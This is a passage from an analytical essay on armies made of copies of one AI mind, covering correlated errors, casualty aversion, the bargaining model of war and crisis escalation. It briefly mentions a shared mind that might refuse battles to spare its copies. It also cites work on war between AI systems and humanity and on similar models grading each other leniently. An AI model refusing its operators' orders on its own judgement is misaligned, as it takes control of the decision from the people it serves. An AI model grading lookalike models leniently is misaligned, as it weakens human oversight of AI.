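A machine army may also gain less from retreating. The Allies brought more than 338,000 soldiers out of Dunkirk in 1940 and left most of their heavy equipment behind, because trained people were harder to replace. A force of copies could send its experience home by radio in minutes, so it would lose only equipment by leaving its units behind. Its commanders might reasonably let the last units fight on, as long as the radio worked and the factories could replace the machines.

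Commanders of machines that always advance could get used to ordering frontal assaults with heavy losses, and run out of machines before the enemy ran out of soldiers. A general whose soldiers may refuse or run has a reason to find a way to take a hill with fewer losses. Lyall and Zhukov expected commanders with large secret-police sections behind their troops to turn more readily to frontal assaults with heavy losses, and their comparison of two divisions near Leningrad suggests that the sections did help to drive reluctant soldiers forward.

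Human armies are sometimes careless with their soldiers' lives. Lyall and Zhukov cite reports from Ukraine of Russian soldiers who made "meat storm" assaults with troops behind them threatening to shoot anyone who turned back. The generals who order such attacks do not share the danger and may place very little value on a conscript's life. A shared mind that planned its own attacks would lose copies of itself in them. If it regarded each copy as a life, it would count the narrowest victory in the table as 680 deaths, and might wait for more units or refuse the battle.

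A defence ministry would have its own view of how much the mind should value each copy. A force trained to value copies highly might give up a bridge that thousands of refugees still had to cross, while one trained to place almost no value on them would hold the bridge but might also defend a worthless hill until no units were left.

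## How a shared mind changes the spread of battle outcomes

Lanchester's equations predict the same winner every time two given forces meet, but real battles are less predictable because units make good and bad decisions, such as guessing right about an ambush or taking the wrong road. In a large human army, many of these decisions cancel out. If copies of one mind all make the same decision, nothing offsets it, so the force's results may vary more widely than a human army's, from extremely good to extremely bad. The counterargument is that such a force would be steadier, because it would lose fewer units to panic and confusion and would learn faster from its defeats.

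### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose *N* units fight a battle, and each has a probability *p* of succeeding at its task. The correlation between any two units' results, again on a scale from 0 to 1, is ρ (the Greek letter rho). On average, a share *p* of the units succeeds, whatever the correlation. The variance of that share measures how far it strays from the average from one battle to the next:

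*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent units, and it shrinks as the force grows. The part in brackets accounts for units succeeding or failing together. Each unit has *N* − 1 others, and the higher ρ is, the more each of them adds to the variance. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the share.

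With 100 independent units and *p* = 0.6, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4/100, or 0.0024, and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so between 50 and 70 per cent of the units succeed in nearly every battle. If ρ is 0.5, the part in brackets is 50.5, the variance is about 0.12 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Battles in which almost all the units succeed, or almost all fail, are then common.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the share that succeeds | Number of independent units that would vary as much | Chance that more than half of the 100 units succeed |
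|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | About 9 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | About 2 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 60% |

Because ρ alone does not determine the chances in the last column, we also assume, as in the earlier example of refusals, that all the units act as one in a fraction ρ of battles and separately in the rest.

Adding units does little to reduce this spread. If ρ is 0.5, a force of a million has almost the same standard deviation as a force of 100. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model of the capital a firm would need to cover its AI agents' financial mistakes. The firm needs $2,245 for a single agent. With 256 independent agents it needs only $153 per agent, but if all 256 run on the same base model it still needs $782 per agent.

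A wide spread of outcomes hurts a force that expects to win and helps one that expects to lose. If *p* is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the chance that more than half of 100 units succeed is less than 2 per cent when the units are independent, but 40 per cent when they all succeed or fail together. A weak state might therefore welcome this gamble, while a strong one would want to avoid it.

Human units are not independent either, because they share a plan, a doctrine, the weather and sometimes faulty equipment. American submarines entered the Second World War with a torpedo that ran about ten feet too deep and often failed to explode, however well each captain aimed it. Nobody has measured ρ, the correlation between units, for a human army in battle, but even a value of 0.1 would give a standard deviation of 0.16. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 would roughly double the standard deviation. The sevenfold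 increase, from 0.05 to 0.35, applies only if human units share nothing.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers have long worried about common-mode failure because building in spares doesn't protect against it. An aircraft with three copies of a vital system can survive the loss of one or two, but not a vibration that breaks all three. To address this problem in software, computer scientists in the 1970s proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and following the majority result. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

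Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from the same description. Each program used radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it was run on a million more, which Knight and Leveson thought might represent about twenty years of real use.

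Each of the 27 programs was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to the software blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, so people who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same places.

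Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that voting might still work if engineers allowed for shared faults.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Their 69 attempts used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

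Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. A vote can overrule a bad program unless most of the voters share its mistake.

These programs are more like the separate minds of a human army than like copies of one mind. Copies would be like one program running on 27 computers, where any fault appears on all of them. The experiments show that people who work separately share more mistakes than the simple argument implies, so a human army differs less from a force with one shared mind.

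### Shared mistakes in language models

Rival language models often make the same mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both had got wrong. Among 349 models, pairs did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In another collection, of 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

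Accurate models are hard to compare fairly, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that removes this chance agreement and applied it to 130 models. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few ways to be wrong.

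Forecasting is closer to what a commander does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The real gap is probably smaller, because Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had a significant bias.

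Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) ran the closest test of whether copies' errors cancel, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small, freely available models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, then averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of one model. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes 30 copies equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by 1.7 per cent, whereas independent answers with no common bias would have reduced it by about three-quarters.

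The copies' answers to any one question varied independently around the same wrong number. Letting five copies discuss the question for two further rounds cut their disagreement by 93 per cent but improved their accuracy little, because the shared part of the error did not change. A general who asked five copies for the enemy's strength and then let them confer could end up with five matching estimates that were all badly wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test larger models or models that reason at length before answering, and either might do better.

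The correlation of 0.91 applies to copies that answer the same question, but copies in a battle mostly face different ones. One might be looking for mines while another judges whether a bridge will hold. A model can be poor at the first task and good at the second, so the two copies' results could be nearly unrelated even though their minds are identical. The argument for wide swings in battle outcomes is strongest when every unit has to solve the same problem in the same hour, such as telling real missile launchers from inflatable ones.

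### What a shared mind would steady

Human armies also suffer from confusion that copies might avoid. On 16 June 1815, two days before Waterloo, conflicting orders sent a French corps of about 20,000 men marching back and forth between two battles, and it fought in neither. Copies that could all consult the same map would be less likely to make this mistake. They would also arrive on time more often and keep fighting when human troops might panic.

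If each soldier's bad luck is independent of everyone else's, it already cancels out in a large force, and by the formula, removing it would lower the standard deviation for 100 units by at most 0.05. But panic spreads between soldiers, and a corps that loses its way takes thousands of soldiers out of the battle together, so both raise ρ in human armies. A shared mind might remove some causes of correlation while adding others. Whether overall correlation rises or falls depends on how often armies lose battles through panic and confusion compared with how often the shared mind would be wrong, and nobody has figures for either.

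Better coordination also raises *p*, because units support each other at the right moment. But copies can get in each other's way because they reason alike. If a hundred vehicles separately choose the emptiest road, they will fill it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about financial markets, where AI traders with correlated errors move the prices they all react to next, so mistakes can compound. The vehicles could divide the roads among themselves by radio or, if out of contact, use a rule that sends them different ways, such as choosing a road by serial number.

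### Lessons that reach every unit

The American navy took nearly two years, until the autumn of 1943, to correct all the faults in its torpedoes. Captains reported misses and duds, but officials ashore at first blamed the crews. A shared-mind force would know much sooner that the same failures were happening everywhere, and if its own judgement was at fault, it could send a correction to every unit it could reach.

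Learning of this kind raises *p*, which also narrows the spread when *p* is above 0.5. In a force of 100 with ρ at 0.5, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.21. A force that starts the war with a serious blind spot might end it with better and more predictable results than any human army, provided it can recognise the blind spot. Rounds of discussion did not help the models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests find their shared error, but those models lacked the evidence of a wrong answer that a battle supplies.

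A bad lesson would spread just as fast as a good one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but by then many of the machines needed repair by hand. An army could make a similar mistake by learning the wrong lesson from one battle. Suppose a column driving at night survives because the enemy has run out of ammunition, but the army credits the darkness. Human units would draw various conclusions, and their later results would help to show which was right. If every copy switched to driving at night, the army would have no daytime results for comparison. It could teach the lesson to a tenth of its units first and compare their results with those of the rest, but if the lesson was right, the other units would have to wait to benefit from it.

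### Variety by design

A force can reduce ρ deliberately. Suppose 100 vehicles must reach a town by one of two roads, and the enemy has mined one road so heavily that nothing gets through. If all the vehicles take the same road, either all 100 arrive or none do. If 50 take each road, exactly 50 arrive. Both plans deliver 50 vehicles on average, so the better choice depends on how many the mission needs. Keeping them together works half the time whether the mission needs 40 or 60, while splitting them always works for 40 and never for 60.

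Splitting a force makes total failure less likely, but it also weakens the force in combat. Under Lanchester's square law, two groups of 50 that fight the same enemy one after the other are about as strong as a single group of 71, because 50² + 50² = 5,000 and the square root of 5,000 is about 71. Splitting a force of 100 this way therefore reduces its effective strength by nearly a third.

Adding randomness to each copy's judgement helps much less than dividing the copies between plans. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the setting that makes a model's answers more varied, the spread of the answers grew more than fourfold, but the group's error changed by at most about 1 per cent because the answers were still scattered around the same wrong number.

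Using several models addresses the shared error more directly, though the gain depends on the task. In the same tests, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two copies of one model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent, but none of 4,928 mixtures clearly beat a team made up entirely of the most accurate model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but voting could not identify which one. Models that interpret images, as a drone's would, have similar limits. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 of them were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

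On these results, a ministry with one excellent model and four mediocre ones should use the excellent one everywhere if it wants the best average performance. But if a third of its vehicles run a different model, a flaw that would have stopped every vehicle may leave that third still moving, and a general might accept a slightly worse average in return. The second model would need to have different flaws from the first, and models similar to the ones being compared are poor judges of whether it does. Goel and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own.

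Testing also can't fully establish that two models fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. An army could show that two models fail independently on common problems and still not know whether they would fail together on a rare problem that decides a war.

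Engineers also use variety to detect mistakes without knowing the right answer. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A weapon could likewise hold its fire when its programs disagree. That would suit a checkpoint, where waiting is often safe, but a vehicle under attack may have no safe default.

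### From one battle to a whole war

Within a single battle, a shared mind makes units perform more alike. If the correlation ρ between units is 1, they don't differ at all, and a commander who sees the first ten of a hundred succeed can rely on the other ninety. The variation shifts to differences between battles. Supporters and critics of the variance argument can therefore disagree about the same force, because one side looks at how evenly its units perform within a battle and the other at how its results vary from one battle to the next.

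Over a whole war, the spread of outcomes depends on whether the battles resemble each other. Suppose a force's units all succeed or fail together, and the force has a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle. If every battle poses a new problem, it has a 73 per cent chance of winning most of a series of nine, and a higher chance in a longer series. If every battle poses the same problem, which the force has a 40 per cent chance of being unable to solve, its chance of winning most of the nine stays at 60 per cent. An enemy who discovered such a weakness would make sure that every battle posed that problem. Even without such an enemy, governments would find it harder to predict who would win, and so to judge what a settlement was worth.

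If the force corrects the flaw after its first defeat, it loses at most one battle in nine. The argument that a shared mind makes outcomes steadier is therefore strong for a long war that starts with small engagements. The argument that it makes them vary more is strong for a short war, or for any war in which the first defeat is large enough to be decisive. Egypt lost most of its air force on the first morning of the Six-Day War in June 1967 and could not replace the aircraft in time to use anything its commanders had learned from the attack.

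## Deciding to go to war when few lives are at risk

A government that expects a war to kill thousands of its soldiers has to justify those deaths to voters, or to the generals and party officials who keep it in power. With a shared-mind force, it would have far fewer deaths to justify, because the units at the front would be machines. Whether that makes war more likely depends on how strongly soldiers' deaths restrain governments now, and on what other reasons governments would still have to settle disputes without fighting.

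### How deaths reduce support for a war

The political scientist John Mueller compared American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars with American casualties up to that point. In a passage from his 1973 book quoted in Miller (2007), he calculated that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold, so a rise from 100 to 1,000 reduced support as much as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Mueller later compared both wars with Iraq, in an article quoted in Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq*. In all three, reluctant supporters turned against the war early, and support then fell more slowly because the remaining supporters were more committed.

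Falling support also reduces a president's influence over other politicians. A war at first gives a president an advantage over Congress, according to research by Susanne Schorpp and Charles Finocchiaro described in LSE's *Wars can strengthen U.S. presidents' policy gains in Congress* (2017). As casualties rise, the public begins to blame the president, and members of Congress can oppose him more safely.

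Mueller's account does not easily explain why support for a war sometimes recovers, since total casualties never fall. History News Network reports that 66 per cent of Americans supported the Korean War in August 1950, when about 5,000 American soldiers had died. By December, after Chinese forces had inflicted a series of defeats, support had fallen to 39 per cent. It rose again a few months later as American forces went back on the attack, although more than 20,000 had died by then. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver concluded that the public is "defeat-phobic, not casualty-phobic".

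In *Success Matters*, an article on the Iraq war, Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) reanalysed published polls and ran their own. They found that people tolerate deaths more readily if they think the war is right and expect it to succeed, and that the expectation of success matters more. A critic in *Casualties and Polls* objected that it was artificial to divide the war into three phases and measure casualties separately in each, as they had done. It is also hard to separate the effect of casualties from the effect of expected success, since heavy losses are one reason people conclude that a war is failing.

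A shared-mind force would weaken public restraint on war under either theory. If Mueller is right, a government with few deaths to report would keep more of its early support. If Feaver and colleagues are right, voters might still turn against a losing war, but they would have fewer deaths to object to. A hopeless war that killed almost none of a country's own people might go on for years because few citizens cared enough to stop it.

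### What surveys found about drones

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack that puts no American soldiers at risk. They recruited more than 3,000 people online and gave each of them one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. In each story, the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and its aim was to strike terrorists, punish a threat to oil shipments, stop mass killings or save a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each story.

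Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They preferred drones to ground troops for all four aims, and to piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings, but the differences were small. Average support for drone strikes was just below "somewhat approve" on a four-step scale, and only slightly lower for the other kinds of attack. Using drones instead of ground troops changed support by about as much as men's support differed from women's. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might lead a closely divided public to support a war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

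Even that may overstate the effect. McDonald and Walsh (2020) pointed out in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that leaders may choose drones when the ground is especially dangerous, so people who read about drones may have imagined a different conflict from people who read about troops. In three new experiments, they led readers to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops could attack, and support for the two then did not differ.

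These experiments are an uncertain guide to a shared-mind force. Americans answered questions about a planned attack by remotely piloted aircraft, whereas Mueller studied opinion over years of mounting losses. Walsh and Schulzke thought that making drones more autonomous would change support little, because drone pilots are already safe. But a shared-mind force could also replace infantry, who are in much more danger than pilots, so it would save far more lives than a change from piloted aircraft to drones. The experiments also can't show how a government that didn't have to answer to voters would behave.

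### Why losing machines may not end a war

In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) argues that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. His argument is theoretical and mostly concerns remotely piloted vehicles, but it depends only on keeping people away from the fighting, so much of it applies to a force whose units share one mind.

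Gartzke expects more frequent conflict because governments could use force after little debate at home, and in places where they would not have risked soldiers. Occupation might also become attractive again. Controlling a hostile population takes many people, which he thinks helped to end European colonial rule, but machines could patrol more cheaply.

Wars between machines would settle less. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer. A battle between machines is good evidence of strength but weak evidence of willingness to suffer, because neither side has risked what it values most. A government whose machines have lost can refuse to give in and build more. Gartzke notes that weeks of bombing in 1991 wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him withdraw from Kuwait.

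Gartzke expects attacks on civilians to increase. If the winning side can't force a surrender by destroying machines, it will be tempted to destroy the enemy's factories and then to kill its people. A weaker side with no enemy soldiers within reach will look for leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians to attack. In 1993 Somali fighters killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, and President Clinton withdrew his forces. If the Americans had sent only machines, the Somalis would have had to find other Americans to kill.

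In the Second World War, Britain and the United States built bombers partly to avoid another trench war. They aimed at military targets at first, but their crews could rarely hit them, so the Allies bombed cities instead. This shows that a technology meant to save lives can end up killing more civilians, but it is weaker evidence that killing civilians makes an enemy give in. Gartzke credits the two atomic bombs with changing the Japanese leadership's plans, but many historians also stress the Soviet declaration of war, which came between the two bombings.

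Some disputes might be settled more peacefully. Gartzke expects governments that know they would lose to a machine army to concede or compromise. He suggests some automated forces might be too valuable to risk, as the great battle fleets were for most of the First World War. A shared-mind force that depended on a few data centres would give its enemy a more useful target than civilians. If one controller ran all the units, destroying that controller might end the fighting.

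### The bargaining model of war

Gartzke's argument draws on the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in a 1995 article. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose countries A and B both claim a province worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning and would suffer losses worth 0.10 from fighting, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.10, or 0.40, to each of them. A prefers any share above 0.40 to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than 0.60. The bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from 0.40 to 0.60 of the province for A.

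Suppose A replaces its soldiers with a shared-mind force and its cost of war falls to 0.01. War is then worth 0.49 to A, and the range narrows to 0.49 to 0.60. If the two sides always settle in the middle, A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.545 without a war.

Low expected losses don't cause war on their own in this model, because B can still offer A slightly more than A would gain by fighting. Even if each side's losses from fighting fall to 0.01, both prefer any split that gives A between 0.49 and 0.51 to war. For war to happen, something else has to prevent a deal, such as disagreement about who would win.

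| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Excess optimism that rules out a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | More than 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.49 to 0.60 | More than 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.51 | More than 0.02 |

The last column gives the difference between A's estimate of its own chance of winning and B's estimate of A's chance. Suppose A estimates its chance at 0.58 and B estimates A's chance at 0.43. At the original costs, A would accept as little as 0.48 and B would give up as much as 0.53, so they could settle. If A's cost falls to 0.01, A would accept no less than 0.57, which is more than B would give up, so they could not settle.

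Fighting that risks few lives can also reopen settled disputes. If A already holds 0.45 of the province, a war fought by soldiers is worth less to A than what it has, so B can safely ignore A's threats. If machines do the fighting instead, war is worth 0.49 to A, and A can credibly demand more. B can keep the peace by conceding another 0.04, but the two countries will have had a crisis they would otherwise have avoided.

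A may also take more risks in bargaining. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 0.5 chance of winning, but A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.10 or only 0.02, and thinks the two equally likely. B will accept a demand for 0.52 either way. It will accept a demand for 0.60 only if its losses would be 0.10, and will otherwise fight. When A's own losses would be 0.10, the larger demand is worth 0.50 to it on average, so A asks for 0.52. When A's losses would be 0.01, the larger demand is worth 0.545, so A asks for 0.60 and goes to war half the time. The war happens because A doesn't know what B's losses would be, but A would not have taken the risk if its own losses had been as high as 0.10.

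In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) contrast drones with nuclear weapons, which may prevent wars by making them enormously destructive. By the same reasoning, a shared-mind force would make war more likely by putting fewer lives at risk, unless its enemies could still endanger many people by attacking cities.

### Disagreement about strength

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a war between AI systems and people, including the case of a swarm of identical agents. Some of his reasoning also applies to human governments with shared-mind forces. He argues that people struggle to measure what AI systems can do, because test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, even the designers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, and a system may behave unpredictably in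 conditions that differ from its tests. Satellite images could show how many vehicles a shared-mind force had, but not how good their judgement was.

Goldstein accepts that both sides might find the odds of winning equally hard to estimate and still agree on them. He expects humans and AI systems to disagree partly because they would analyse evidence differently. That reason applies less to two human governments, but they would have other reasons to disagree. Each would know the results of its own tests but not the enemy's, and each could gain by exaggerating its strength. A government could prove its strength by letting the enemy test a copy of the mind its forces share, but the enemy would also learn that mind's weaknesses.

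A shared mind's results might vary widely from battle to battle because its units make the same mistakes. If so, governments will disagree for longer about how well it fights. Suppose 100 units fight in a border clash, and two governments want to know whether each unit's chance of success is 0.6 or 0.4. If the units succeed or fail independently and 60 succeed, a government that first thought the two figures equally likely can be almost certain that 0.6 is right. If all the units succeed or fail together, the clash is only one trial, and a success should raise that government's confidence in 0.6 only from 50 to 60 per cent. Two governments that began with very different estimates would probably still disagree afterwards.

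Unpredictable wars could also favour peace. A government that fears losing everything more than it wants to win everything would accept a smaller share in a settlement to avoid the gamble of war, which widens the bargaining range. But a weak state that welcomed the gamble would have less reason to settle.

### When one update changes the odds

Even governments that agree on each side's current odds of winning may fight if they expect those odds to change. Goldstein calls such a change a power shift. The side growing stronger can promise not to demand more later, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. The other side may therefore prefer to fight now.

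Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today, and a software update next month will raise it to 0.65. The winner keeps the province for good, and each side's losses from fighting equal 0.10 of the province's value. If B attacks today, war is worth 0.40 to it. If B waits, A will fight rather than accept less than 0.55, so B can get at most 0.45 and may decide to wait. If A's losses would be only 0.01, A will fight rather than accept less than 0.64. B can then get at most 0.36 by waiting, so it does better by attacking today. In this simple version, B attacks whenever the expected rise in A's chance of winning is larger than the two sides' losses added together.

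Goldstein argues that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, because rivals can adjust their bargains as a gradual shift proceeds. His example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A human army usually needs years to become much stronger, and its rivals can watch it grow. An update could improve the judgement of a force of copies overnight, though it would not add vehicles or ammunition.

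If A kept the update secret, B would have no reason to attack before it arrived. But afterwards B would underestimate A, and the two might go to war because they disagreed about the odds of winning. B might also attack because it suspected an update that didn't exist.

Goldstein suggests preventing power shifts by limiting how quickly AI systems improve. Two rival governments could agree to limit updates to their forces, but the limit would favour whichever was already ahead. They would also need a way to check that neither was secretly preparing an update. Shulman's joint inspection teams might help, though an inspector who understood the software well enough to check it could also learn how to defeat it.

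### Whether the enemy believes the threat

A state can get a better settlement from an opponent only if the opponent believes that the state would fight. Gartzke argues that relying on machines makes this harder to believe. Using them shows that the state is sensitive to casualties, and the opponent may suspect that it would have stayed out of the dispute if it had needed to risk soldiers. The opponent might then expect the state to give up after a few deaths.

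During the Cold War, the Western garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that its soldiers could still die in a way that would make it very hard for their governments to stay out of the war. A garrison of machines would have been a much weaker sign that those governments would join the war, even if the machines had fought better than the soldiers.

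Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about armed drones in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats*. She argues that an enemy may not believe a threat that would be very expensive to carry out, because it can expect the other side to tire of the expense. Drones are cheap enough for a government to keep using them for years, and it can use them to punish particular people. Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers, who considered costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. Their opinions are better evidence than theory alone, but they don't show how a government would respond to a real threat.

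Which of them is right probably depends on the size of the demand. If A threatens to destroy B's smuggling boats until the smuggling stops, B should believe the threat, because A loses little by continuing. If A demands a province, B may wonder whether A will keep fighting once missiles hit A's cities. In the model, A's cost of 0.01 makes its threat credible only if B can't raise that cost. If B can raise it to 0.20, B needs to know how much A cares about the province, and B can learn very little about that from A's use of machines.

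The United States has used drones mainly against armed groups that could not strike back at American cities, so neither argument has been tested much between well-armed states. Zegart's argument should apply best where factories can replace the machines as fast as the enemy destroys them, and Gartzke's where the enemy has long-range weapons.

A government could instruct every unit of a shared-mind force to resist an invasion whatever the losses and show the enemy that instruction, a commitment it couldn't make with drones. But it could also withdraw the instruction overnight, so the enemy would want proof that the government had given up the power to do so. A simpler way to make the threat believable would be to put human lives at risk again, as in Berlin, by stationing soldiers beside the machines.

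## Escalation in a crisis

A crisis can turn violent before either government has decided to fight. For example, a patrol boat might fire at a shadow and the other side might fire back. Each government must then choose between using more force and letting the matter drop. A shared-mind force might escalate such an incident faster than a human army. It could respond before a commander had time to step in, it would have no officer whose judgement differed from the rest, and if one unit misread a signal, the others might all make the same mistake.

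### Officers who held back

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

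Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors had other sources of warning, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no one person could have started a nuclear war, because a launch needed confirmation from several systems. Others reply that Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn and would have had only minutes to decide.

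Petrov later said that he had never been certain the alarm was false. He also said that his colleagues, who unlike him had only a military education, would probably have reported an attack. If he was right, a warning service staffed by copies of a typical officer would have passed on the alarm whoever was on shift. Copies of Petrov would have dismissed it every time, but they might also have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles.

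The other famous case is from 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm the captain down.

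The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov voted no, goes beyond what Orlov described. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave such an order. In Arkhipov's 1997 account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired, and the captain took this for an attack. All these accounts rely on decades-old memories.

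As with other orders, separate minds provide the strongest check when one refusal is enough to prevent an attack. The officers of B-59 were hardly independent, since they had all been through the same heat, bad air and silence from Moscow, but one of them still saw the situation differently.

A force of copies would still have some protection against false alarms. Sunlight reflected off clouds can trigger a false alarm in a warning satellite but not in a radar, so a mind that compared the two would have had the same reason for doubt as the Soviet command in 1983. But if its training had led it to trust the satellites too much, every copy would discount the radar data.

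### Flash wars

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by almost a tenth, much of it within minutes, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Prices soon recovered most of the loss. In *Army of None*, Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which two enemies' autonomous weapons react to each other in a similar way and the fighting spreads before people understand what started it. Nobody has the authority to halt two rival armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

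Fighting escalates when each side responds to an attack with a stronger one, and faster responses leave less time to change course. Suppose two forces respond to each attack with one that is 10 per cent stronger. After 24 rounds, the attacks are about ten times as strong as at the start. If officers take an hour to approve each response, this takes a day, which leaves time to telephone the enemy. Machines that respond in a second would reach the same point in less than half a minute. But if each response is 10 per cent weaker than the attack before it, 24 rounds reduce the attacks to about 8 per cent of their original strength, however fast the forces respond.

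Two batteries of automatic guns could start a flash war without sharing a mind, but a shared mind could spread the fighting more widely. If copies pool what they see, a clash at one border post could change the behaviour of every unit on the border within seconds. In a human army, the neighbouring regiment might not hear about it until morning. Goldstein adds that an enemy facing very fast AI systems would have to decide faster too, and that people make more mistakes when they hurry.

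*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which people commanded forces that included many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. One game can establish only that such things are possible, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

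*Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis simulations held in early 2023 that randomly varied how far a rival power had adopted AI. The variation had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This result is compatible with RAND's, because the players' plans may stay the same even if fast machines later carry them out in ways nobody wanted.

### Limits that enemies can recognise

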